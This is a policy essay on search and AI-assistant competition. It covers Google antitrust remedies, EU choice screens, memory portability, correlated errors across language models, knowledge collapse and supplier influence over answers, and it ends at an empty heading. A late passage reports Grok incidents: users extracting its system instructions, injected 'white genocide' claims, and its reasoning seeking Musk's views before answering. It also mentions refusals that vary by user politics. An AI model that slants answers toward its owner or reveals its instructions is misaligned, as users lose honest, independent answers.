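| Google shares its click and query data with Bing | 88.9 | $0.01 |
| Users are attentive, informed and free to switch at no cost | 75.8 | $5.92 |
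| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1 | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then a choice screen appears | 74.1 | $0.06 |

On these estimates, Google would keep about three-quarters of the market even if only quality and taste affected people's choices, though Bing's share would more than double, from 11% to 24%. A delayed choice screen would raise Bing's share slightly above 24% without making users worse off on average, because people would try Bing first and could then leave. It would be awkward to introduce, since a regulator would have to order browsers to start with a search engine that most of their users don't currently want.

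The study covers only desktop computers, and its participants were better educated and better paid than US adults in general. Three of its authors have worked at Microsoft Research, one has consulted for Google, and Microsoft supplied data. The authors call their analysis of data sharing speculative because it relies on strong assumptions and on how Bing's results for new queries improved as searches accumulated. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches in which users click the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%.

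This small effect is hard to reconcile with the importance Mehta gave to user data. Part of the difference may be that the model starts from today's Google and Bing, so it can't show what would have happened over the previous decade if Apple had built a search engine or Neeva had found more users. It also leaves out the advertising revenue that pays for default contracts, which may be the more powerful part of the loop.

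### Annual contracts and the payment ban

In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta banned exclusive contracts for Google's search and AI products, including its Gemini assistant. He also ordered Google to share some search data, but refused to make it sell Chrome. Google may still pay to be the default, as long as distributors can change their default every year and set a different one for uses such as private browsing.

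Annual contracts let rivals bid every year rather than every several years. They also let Apple try another search engine in private browsing while Google remains the default elsewhere in Safari. But if a default is worth more to Google than to anyone else, Google can outbid its rivals every year. Mehta recognised that distributors would have reason to stay with Google because it could pay more.

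The government had asked him to ban payments for defaults. He agreed that a ban could stimulate competition but refused because Apple, phone manufacturers, wireless carriers and browser developers might lose revenue, which could lead to higher prices or worse products in their own markets. He couldn't be certain this would happen, but considered the risk reason enough. He also cited a study that predicted a large fall in Google's share and a large loss for consumers, much as Allcott and colleagues' simulation of Bing as the universal default did. He thought AI companies were in a better financial position to compete for distribution than existing search engines had been. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition didn't recover.

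The U.S. Department of Justice argues in its cross-appeal that Mehta asked these questions in the wrong order. It relies on the Supreme Court's 1961 decision in *United States v. du Pont*, under which a court must first determine which remedies would restore competition, and may consider hardship to others only when choosing among those remedies. The government says Mehta never determined whether his order would restore competition without a payment ban. It also argues that the order leaves Apple with the same reason to stay out of search, because a large revenue share can discourage entry even without an exclusivity clause. *Google Urges DC Circ. To Nix DOJ's Search Win* (Perlman, 2026) reports that Google wants the whole ruling overturned and told the appeals court that the government was using antitrust law to punish a successful competitor. When the government filed its brief on October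 21, 2026, the court had not scheduled oral argument.

The effect of a ban on search is hard to predict. Apple might accept money from Microsoft to make Bing the default, which would reduce Google's share by roughly the 39 points found in the simulation. But Apple could also keep Google as the default without payment, because most of its customers prefer it, or build its own search engine, since doing so would no longer mean giving up $20 billion a year. Building its own would help epistemic independence the most, because it could create another large web index with a different owner, but it would also take the longest.

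Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars propose a compromise called "Pay for Half". Google could pay for default status on only a fraction of devices, and other companies, including AI developers, would compete for the rest. Distributors would keep some of their income from Google. Millions of people would also use another search engine, which the experiment suggests matters far more than another settings menu. Many would prefer Google and have to switch back, so the proposal would work better if their devices later reminded them that they could.

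### Choice screens in Europe

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required gatekeepers to ask users to choose a search engine, browser and virtual assistant at first use, instead of applying their own defaults.

In Europe, the measured effects of changing defaults and adding choice screens have been small for the market leaders. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, estimates that the EU's Digital Markets Act lowered Google Search's market share by less than 1% and Chrome's by less than 2.5%. A choice screen that the EU imposed on Microsoft in 2010 took about 2 percentage points from Internet Explorer, which had a much worse reputation than Google's products. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, find that changes to default settings reduced Google's search share by less than 1 percentage point in the European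 Economic Area, but by more than 10 points in Russia and Turkey.

These larger falls are poor evidence for choice screens. Russia also made Google end its exclusive contracts and let manufacturers preinstall rival search engines, and Yandex was a strong domestic alternative. Turkey didn't require a choice screen. It stopped Google from demanding or paying for exclusive placement, and Huawei, a major phone supplier there, then switched its default to Yandex. If anything, Turkey's experience supports restrictions on payments, at least where a capable rival is available to become the default.

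*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared daily use of Firefox, a small rival to the default browsers, in 27 EU countries with its use in 43 countries outside the EU. From 15 months after the EU's choice-screen rules took effect, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones and iPads than it would otherwise have been, and 12% higher on Android. Apple showed the choice screen to existing users when they opened Safari on updated software, whereas Android showed it mainly on new or reset devices. Apple later removed the option to postpone the choice, and now replaces Safari with the newly chosen browser in the row of apps at the bottom of the home screen.

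Two of the study's authors work for Mozilla, which makes Firefox and supplied the data. Even so, the results are compatible with the leaders' small losses, because a browser with 1% of users that grows by 113% gains only a little over one percentage point. That growth may still give it enough users to justify further development. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) and other EU measures deal with different parts of the problem, but a choice screen at least seems able to help a small alternative survive. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that users have selected Firefox through the screens more than six million times, and that people who choose it this way are five times as likely to keep it.

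Someone who picks the Firefox browser may still end up using Google Search, because Google has paid Mozilla to make it the default search engine. A choice screen for AI assistants could have the same problem if several of the assistants listed used one company's model or web index.

### Access to the phone's features

An assistant that a user has chosen may also work less well than the one built into the phone. On Android, Google's Gemini can respond to a spoken wake word, read what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps. Assistants that users install themselves have mostly lacked these abilities. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains a decision of July 16, 2026 that requires Google to open 11 Android features to rivals. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, according to the same document.

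Under the decision, a user will be able to start a rival assistant with a wake word or a long press of the home button. With the user's consent, the assistant will be able to use the microphone, camera and screen, search data that apps store on the phone and operate other apps. It will also be able to run in the background and use the AI models built into Android. Whether or not the rival is the default assistant, Google must provide all this free of charge and make it work as well as it does for Google's own services. Google must make most of the changes by August 1, 2027. It has until August 1, 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, so that a user could ask two of them the same question aloud.

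Google may limit five of the features, including control of other apps and access to their stored data, to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. Some screening makes sense, because an assistant that can read messages and place orders can do serious damage. But Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that Google will define the detailed conditions, approve any outside certifiers and have the power to suspend a rival's access temporarily. It adds that requirements such as "advanced reasoning capabilities" are hard for a regulator to test. The Commission had refused to give Apple similar discretion in an earlier decision on connected devices. The final decision also requires fewer published progress reports from Google than the draft did, so outsiders will find it harder to notice delays.

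The decision doesn't stop phone manufacturers from selling the default position. A rival assistant could get equal technical access in 2027 and still lose most of the inattentive users to whichever company had paid for the home button. Equal access should still make a paid trial or a choice screen more informative, because users would be comparing assistants with the same permissions.

A week later, on July 23, the European Commission found that Google had broken the DMA's rule against self-preferencing, which is ranking one's own services above similar services from others. According to the decision, Google Search favored Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games. The Commission fined Google and ordered it to stop. Here the user has already chosen a search engine, and its owner uses that position to steer them to its other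 services. The services named don't include AI summaries. To apply the same rule to them, the Commission would probably have to show that an AI answer is a separate service from the search results, not just a new way of presenting them.

### How far the search evidence applies to AI assistants

People often seek out AI assistants by name. ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot before it was built into any major phone, and tens of millions of people went to its website or installed its app. They had already overcome the inattention that keeps a third of desktop users with their default search engine. Mehta drew hope from this kind of change, writing that generative AI might prove a game changer in search, according to PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy over 21 AI model share*.

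Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars answer that AI companies need the same access points as any other entrant, and that Google may still pay to make Gemini a default. *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*, by Economic Liberties, a group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, treats Gemini's growth as evidence that the current order is too weak. But Google improved its models while promoting them on phones and in search, and market shares can't separate the two causes. Finding out how many Gemini users would stay if they had tried the alternatives would require an experiment like Allcott and colleagues', with people paid to change assistants.

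The evidence on search defaults applies almost directly to AI summaries in search results, because whichever company wins the default search contract for Safari also supplies the AI answer at the top of the results page.

Apple's agreement with Google extends Google's reach in a different way. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year arrangement under which Apple's next generation of AI models, including those behind a new version of its assistant, Siri, would build on Gemini. Bloomberg had reported earlier that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year. Google pays Apple much more than that for search. Because Apple is the buyer in the AI deal, it would not give up income from that deal by developing a better model itself. But buying Gemini makes it less urgent for Apple to do so, and Apple is one of the few companies with the money and devices to become another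 major independent supplier.

Under this arrangement, Apple runs the models on its own devices and servers and decides how Siri behaves. Different companies would therefore control Siri and Gemini at several layers, even though their models share an origin. An iPhone owner who checks Siri's answer with Gemini would get a less independent second opinion than they might expect from two separate brands.

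### Memory and the cost of leaving

Switching search engines is almost no trouble, by Allcott and colleagues' estimate, because a new one works about as well on the first day as it does later. An AI assistant may become more useful over time because it can store facts from the user, such as an allergy or their children's names, and draw on months of earlier conversations. A rival that is slightly better in general but has no information about the user can therefore be worse for that user for quite a while. This would also distort a free trial. Two weeks were enough for many people to discover that they liked Bing, but an assistant that starts with an empty memory might make a poor impression in that time.

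The obvious remedy is data portability, the ability to take one's data to another service. EU data protection law gives people the right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided to a company. European regulators interpret this right as covering records of a person's activity, but not the conclusions a company draws from them. An assistant's memory contains both kinds of information. A user who writes "I'm allergic to penicillin" has provided that fact, but a note that they prefer short answers and worry about their health may be the system's inference. The DMA goes further by requiring continuous, real-time access to data, but only for services the Commission has designated. The eight Google services it designated in 2023 include Search, Android and Chrome, but not Gemini.

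Companies that want to attract users have reason to make moving easier. ChatGPT lets users download their conversations, and in late 2025 Anthropic introduced a way to bring memories into Claude. The user asks the old assistant to write out everything it remembers about them, then pastes the text into the new one. This is quick and needs no cooperation between the two companies, but the old assistant may leave things out, and the user can't easily tell what is missing. A complete export of conversations avoids that problem but can run to thousands of pages, and the new assistant has to work out what matters in them. Neither method moves the permissions that let an assistant read the user's email or calendar, so the user has to grant those again.

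The Android decision could make it easier to switch assistants, because it gives rivals access to data that apps keep on the phone. If users can give any assistant access to their appointments, messages and travel plans, a new one can learn much of what it needs without any data from the old one. A single supplier then controls less of the information an assistant needs. But more companies can also see sensitive information, which is a reason to let users share some kinds of data and withhold others.

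When an assistant stores information about a user, leaving it becomes harder than checking its answers with another assistant. Anyone can ask a second assistant whether SpaceX is a public company without moving any data. Checking is harder when the answer depends on personal details, as when someone asks whether a new medicine is safe with the three they already take. The second assistant needs the same medical details as the first, and people will often not bother to type them in again.

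## Why several AI systems can make the same mistakes

Someone who asks a second assistant may learn less than they expect, because different systems tend to get the same questions wrong. Researchers call this correlated error and measure it by giving several models the same questions and recording which each one gets wrong.

### How much a second opinion is worth

Let $r$ be the correlation between two systems' errors. At $r = 0$, knowing that one system is wrong about a question tells you nothing about the other. At $r = 1$, they are always wrong about the same questions. If $n$ equally accurate systems each have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $r$, then the variance of their average error is

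$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

Independent systems would have a variance of only $\sigma^2/n$. So the $n$ correlated systems are as good as a smaller number of independent ones, which is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Five systems with $r = 0.6$ are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so with $r = 0.6$ it never exceeds 1.67, however many systems are added. The 0.6 is only an illustration, though some of the measurements below are close to it.

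The effective number describes how precise an average is. It doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right, and as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, it is exact for raw errors only if all the systems' errors have the same variance. A person comparing two answers needs to know how often both are wrong. If each system is wrong with probability $p$, that happens with probability

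$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

If two systems are each wrong 10% of the time, they are both wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent, and 6.4% of the time when the correlation between their errors is 0.6. At that correlation, comparing their answers to yes-or-no questions reveals only 36% of the first system's errors, compared with 90% under independence. When the two agree, they are still wrong 6.9% of the time, which is not much better than the 10% for one system alone. With independent errors, they would be wrong 1.2% of the time when they agree.

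If a question has many possible answers, two systems can both be wrong and still disagree, which at least warns the user. So it also matters how often two systems that are both wrong give the same answer.

### Measured correlations

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the second question on a large scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. In a separate set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages leave out the questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so they are not values of $r$. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés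 matched job descriptions, and compared those ratings with their own. The models' deviations from the researchers' ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

Models from the same company shared more errors in the two multiple-choice datasets. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. When GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs, each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Across a wider group of frontier models, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, so knowing which company made each model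 barely helped predict whether their errors were independent.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would be right 99.99% of the time. Kohli estimated that the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

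Numerical estimates and forecasts give similar results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured errors among 21 AI judges of product labels for online shops.

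| Study | Task | Systems | Mean correlation | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spiro | Forecasting events | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | Rating résumés | 20 | about 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Estimating quantities | 15 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Comparing responses | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | Relating two sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | Judging product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

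Spiro's figure probably overstates the problem. Two forecasters who each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. Many real events are partly unpredictable in the same way. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) finds a much lower correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, while a group of weaker models in the same test averaged 0.90 with one another. So the numbers depend heavily on the task and the models, and none of the tasks in the table is quite the same as asking an assistant for a fact.

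The closest evidence comes from exams. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were wrong on legal questions picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the majority vote was often wrong even when a model had the correct answer.

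Agreement can still be strong evidence on some questions. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve the same problems separately. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.47. On 500 competition mathematics problems, all four agreed 85% of the time, and 99.5% of those unanimous answers were right. On graduate-level science questions, only 77% of unanimous answers were right.

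Liu attributes the difference to how wrong answers cluster. Let $s$ be the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most common wrong answer. If four models are all wrong, they all give that answer with probability $s^4$, which is 0.8% for $s = 0.3$ but 66% for $s = 0.9$. Slips in a long calculation lead to many different wrong numbers. In the science questions, the models tended to apply the same textbook convention where it didn't fit. The SpaceX question is similar to the science questions, because every model whose training data ended before the share sale learned the same outdated answer.

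Letting the models discuss a question doesn't necessarily make their answers more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič put copies of one model in teams and had them revise their estimates after seeing each other's. Three rounds reduced the spread of the answers by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged.

These studies measure shared errors better than they explain them. Most developers train on much of the same public text and then fine-tune their models in similar ways, and some train on the outputs of a rival's model. Hard questions also make errors more correlated, but Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, accounted for only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall in the main dataset. Mistakes in the answer key can look like shared errors, although Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and found that such mistakes explained little. Assistants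 that search the web can also share errors because they read the same page or use the same rented web index.

### What the answers leave out

Comparing two assistants' answers can reveal an error that only one of them makes. An omission they share is harder to notice, because the answers agree and the user has no reason to think about what is missing.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how many different claims models make about a subject. They asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 different ways, split the responses into 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. If a share $p_i$ of the claims falls into group $i$, the diversity of the answers is

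$$D = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Diversity here means the effective number of claims. Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4, but if one of them makes up 97% of what a model writes and the others 1% each, the diversity is 1.2.

Answers became more diverse over about three years in every model family but one. GPT-5 was the most diverse system, averaging 2,621 on the diversity measure, but the top 40 Google results for the same topics reached 3,110, a figure the method tends to understate. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Giving models retrieved web pages to work from raised diversity by about 70% on average. The increase was greater for topics about the United States than for those about many other countries, probably because the researchers ran the search from there. For five of the eight countries compared, the models' claims also matched the English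 Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language one.

The comparison with search covers everything on up to 40 pages. Few people read that many, so someone who opens two results may see fewer claims than someone who reads one long AI answer. But people who open different pages see different claims, and can later correct or inform each other. A diversity score counts false claims as well as true ones, so a higher score isn't always better.

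Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, studied which ideas disappear by comparing eight families of open models before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a model that continues text into a helpful assistant. They asked the models for the best or most promising solution to climate change in 64 wordings, 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. Post-training made renewable energy far more common and made alternative economic systems, social and political approaches, and nuclear power rarer. Answers about poverty and homelessness narrowed in the same way, with more mentions of universal basic income and fewer of reforms affecting landlords.

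The almost 50-fold increase that the paper reports for renewable energy is an odds ratio. With an odds ratio of 45, a topic that used to appear in 10% of answers would appear in 83%, about eight times as often. The prompts, many of which asked for a single sentence about the best solution, also encouraged the models to give similar answers. Asking the models to brainstorm first restored some of the variety, and a model that specialised in climate kept more of it. The low-cost commercial models in the study mentioned nuclear power much more often than the open models did, so they were not just more extreme versions of them.

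Some narrowing is desirable, because post-training is meant to remove bad and toxic answers. But here, several companies' models moved in the same direction on questions with no agreed answer. This can happen without anyone deliberately shaping the answers, and a user who consulted all the models would not notice it.

### Algorithmic monoculture

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture. This can happen even when variety is valuable. The best-known result, from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), is that everyone can have good reason to adopt a more accurate algorithm and still end up worse off than if nobody had.

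In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates either with an algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking, or with its own recruiter, whose mistakes are independent of the other recruiter's. One firm, picked at random, hires its top candidate. The other then hires the highest remaining candidate on its list.

Write $U_{XY}$ for the expected quality of the person a firm hires when it uses method $X$ and its rival uses $Y$, with $A$ for the algorithm and $H$ for a human recruiter. Suppose the two methods are equally accurate at first. If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second has to take the list's second choice. With its own recruiter, it often gets a separate first choice, who is better on average, so $U_{HA} > U_{AA}$. Now make the algorithm more accurate until those two are equal. A firm also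 does better against a less accurate rival, because such a rival is more likely to leave the best candidate for it. This gives

$$U_{HH} > U_{HA} = U_{AA}$$

If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm does better by using it, whatever its rival does. But both firms would still hire better people if both used recruiters.

The result depends on firms competing for candidates whom only one of them can hire, on recruiters making independent mistakes, and on the algorithm being only a little more accurate than they are. A much better algorithm makes everyone better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk.

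Kim and colleagues tested the effect on job applicants using real résumés. They simulated 20 firms hiring for the same type of job. Each firm chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of that gap is appropriate, since good judges would agree to reject unsuitable applicants.

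The hiring result doesn't carry over directly to AI answers, because two people who look up the same fact don't compete for it. In both cases, though, people choose what to rely on for their own benefit and ignore how their choice affects others. A reader who uses a slightly less accurate but independent source will sometimes catch an error that everyone else has accepted. Most of the benefit goes to other people, so too few readers will choose such a source.

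### Knowledge collapse

Monoculture refers to many people using one source at the same time. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2025), the political scientist Andrew Peterson asked what happens over time when a cheap source covers only the most common ideas. He defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information people have access to.

Peterson's model treats knowledge as a distribution with common views in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, people either pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution or get a cheaper one from AI, which draws only from the middle. They choose by weighing the cost of each option against the value of earlier samples, and public knowledge is built from the recent samples. In the model's default version, a 20% discount on AI left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as no discount. To illustrate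 the effect of cutting off the tails, suppose that views follow a bell curve and AI reports only those within one standard deviation of the middle. It then covers 68% of what people think, but the standard deviation of the views it reports is only 54% of the original.

A feedback loop could make this worse. As *Doom Researching* (2026) describes it, people write under the influence of AI answers, and developers then train the next models on their writing. Filtering out AI-generated text wouldn't fully prevent this. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article themselves. A detector would correctly label the text as human-written, although the choice of films came from ChatGPT.

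Peterson's result depends on three assumptions that may not hold: AI leaves out rare ideas, people are slow to notice what they are missing, and AI can't add knowledge of its own. Wright and colleagues' finding that diversity has been rising counts against the first, at least as a description of the trend. A different model of knowledge collapse, in which AI leads people to put less effort into learning, similarly assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) calls that assumption increasingly hard to sustain, and the same doubt applies to Peterson's model.

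Whether people notice that an answer is wrong may matter most. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulation of a related puzzle, Rogers' paradox. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, but it needn't make a population more successful, because copied knowledge goes out of date. Adding an AI system that learned from the population's average didn't change this. The paradox disappeared when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer had failed. A cook can tell when a recipe has failed, but someone with a false belief about history or a distant company may never find out unless they come across a source without the same error.

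### When shared errors are worth accepting

AI systems that make many of the same mistakes may still be more accurate than the sources people used before. If they are, a user can be better off with two correlated AI systems than with two independent but less accurate sources. For example, if two independent older sources are each wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong on 4% of questions. Two AI systems that are each wrong 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, are both wrong on 3.1%. The AI systems also disagree on 3.8% of yes-or-no questions, compared with 32% for the older sources, so the user has far fewer conflicting answers to resolve.

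This reply is strong for one person with an everyday question, if the real accuracy is close to those figures. But none of the studies above compares AI answers with the mixture of websites, books and acquaintances that people would otherwise have consulted. Spiro compared the three models with the combined forecasts of people on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and the combined forecasts were considerably more accurate. However, these people were keen forecasters, and the models were old. People's earlier sources were not fully independent either, since many people read the same top search results.

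Spiro also found no sign that the models' biases had spread to the human forecasts after ChatGPT's launch, but the test was too weak to rule out a modest effect.

Greater accuracy is a weaker reason for a society to rely on AI systems than for an individual to do so. If older sources mislead different people about different things, someone usually has the right answer and can correct the others. When most people rely on a few AI systems, errors are rarer, but more people share each one and fewer can object to it.

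Retrieval is probably the best available way to restore variety, because it lets a model report things it would not have produced from its training. Wright and colleagues' 70% increase is good evidence for this, and a current web page would also correct the SpaceX answer. But the benefit depends on how varied the pages are and whether different systems retrieve different ones. If AI text fills the web, models will retrieve their own output. *RAG Collapse* finds that answers become much more alike when a model retrieves documents it wrote itself.

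### What more competitors would add

Competition policy usually aims for more suppliers, which help keep prices down and limit any one owner's control but do much less to reduce shared errors. At the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, three assistants are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 1.7. If three assistants were different enough to lower the correlation to 0.3, they would be equivalent to 1.9, a larger gain than adding seven more similar assistants would bring.

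A new firm that trains on the same public text, or on a leading model's outputs, may make the market more competitive but add little epistemic independence. A firm with its own archives, expert feedback or web index could add more, even if it stayed small. A competition authority that counts only firms and market shares would treat the two entrants alike.

Choosing existing models for their diversity helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models from 20 providers construct their responses, and used those measurements to pick varied groups of five. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. The researchers think the gain was modest partly because today's models differ so little.

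Weaker models can provide some independence, but they also raise more false alarms. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones. The small models were right about 66% of the time. Based on these figures, a small model would expose roughly 55% of a frontier model's errors, while a second frontier model would expose about 40%. But the small model would raise false alarms on 30% of all questions, compared with 3% for the second frontier model. Few users would tolerate that many false alarms, although a newspaper or a regulator checking important answers might.

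Users also need to know which systems are related. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) suggests that institutions that rely on AI reviewers choose them from different model families where possible and record which model each one uses. People who ask a second assistant for another opinion would benefit from the same information. Without it, they cannot tell that the new Siri and Gemini share an origin, or that a small company's chatbot is a larger company's model under another name.

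## How control over answers can become influence over beliefs

AI systems can give many people the same wrong answer without anyone intending it. The company that runs a system can also change the system's answers, deliberately or as a by-product of a business decision, and every user then gets the new version. Whether this changes what people believe depends on how persuasive the answers are and whether anyone notices the change.

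### Where a supplier can change an answer

The earliest opportunity to influence answers is in the training data. In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, invited users of X to reply with "divisive facts" for training it. He described these as politically incorrect but factually true, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). Anyone on X could see that request, but developers acquire most training data out of public view. Klonick and DiResta describe an exception, a deal that the public learned of only because it went through a court. In August 2026 Google bid $10 million and won a bankruptcy auction for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, a defunct US carrier. The records include about 100 million emails, and other developers may never be able to train on them.

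Abiri and Towfigh argue that training gives a model a default outlook that later adjustments hide but don't remove. Their example is Google's Gemini, which followed an instruction to show diverse people and produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google suspended the image feature after users posted the results in early 2024. This example shows only that a crude instruction can fail, and the shift in answers about climate change after post-training suggests that later training can change a model's outlook.

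Standing instructions are the quickest way to change a model's answers, because a few lines of text take effect in every conversation without retraining. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its instructions and found a line telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line and blamed an employee. In May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). People noticed within hours because Grok was posting these replies publicly on X. xAI said that someone had changed the instructions without authorisation, and it began publishing Grok's instructions.

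In July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Days later, Grok posted messages praising Hitler. xAI deleted the line, and later blamed a separate update that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. The same month, Grok 4's displayed reasoning showed it searching for Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said the model had tried to match its company's views, and changed the instructions again. A version reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) tells Grok to take a non-partisan view of subjective political questions and to reject any inappropriate posts of its own that it finds online.

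Outsiders caught all four problems because they could see Grok's replies, instructions or reasoning. A mild slant in private conversations would leave them much less evidence.

Changes in sources are harder to notice. Klonick and DiResta use the term "invisible source skew" for the way AI companies' routine decisions about which sources to retrieve, maintain and acquire gradually shape what people learn. When Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations collapsed in September 2025, Reddit's stock fell more than 10%, so investors had good reason to look for the cause. Promptwatch, which spotted the second collapse, also had a commercial reason to watch, because it sells advice on how to appear in AI answers. A source with no shareholders or marketing department could disappear without anyone noticing. An analysis of more than 34,000 Grokipedia pages found that corrections had stopped, leaving over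 13,000 suggestions waiting for review.

The choice of sources can also give answers a political slant. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares two accounts of Ohio's governor signing an abortion ban in 2019. Wikipedia reports the event neutrally, while Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A text classifier estimated the probability that the writer supports conservatives as almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's. The slant of an assistant's answer may therefore depend on which page it retrieves.

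Commercial arrangements can have a similar effect. *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT used the left-leaning Guardian as a source in 58% of its answers to news questions, the right-leaning Telegraph in 4%, and the BBC in none. The Guardian had a licensing deal with OpenAI, while the BBC had tried to block OpenAI's crawlers, so the pattern could arise without a political motive. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) finds that AI citations are more concentrated than audiences are. In the median country, the concentration index was 537 points higher for citations than for people's attention.

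Ranking matters because an assistant usually reads only some of the pages a search returns. In experiments on ordinary search, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015) found that results favouring one candidate shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. They could also hide the bias from participants. Someone who reads an AI answer usually doesn't see the ranking.

A supplier can also decide which questions its system refuses, and for whom. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants with scripted users who revealed a randomly assigned political identity and then asked the same questions. On contentious topics, Claude refused most users but answered conservatives more often, without adopting their views. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. A real user would see only one of these conversations and couldn't detect the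 pattern.

Advertising gives suppliers another reason to change answers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that they would not influence its answers. Newspapers have long made similar promises. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* found that US newspapers wrote less about car safety recalls by manufacturers that advertised more with them. A chatbot could likewise leave out the faults of an advertiser's product, even if every sentence in its answer were true.

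### Pressure from governments

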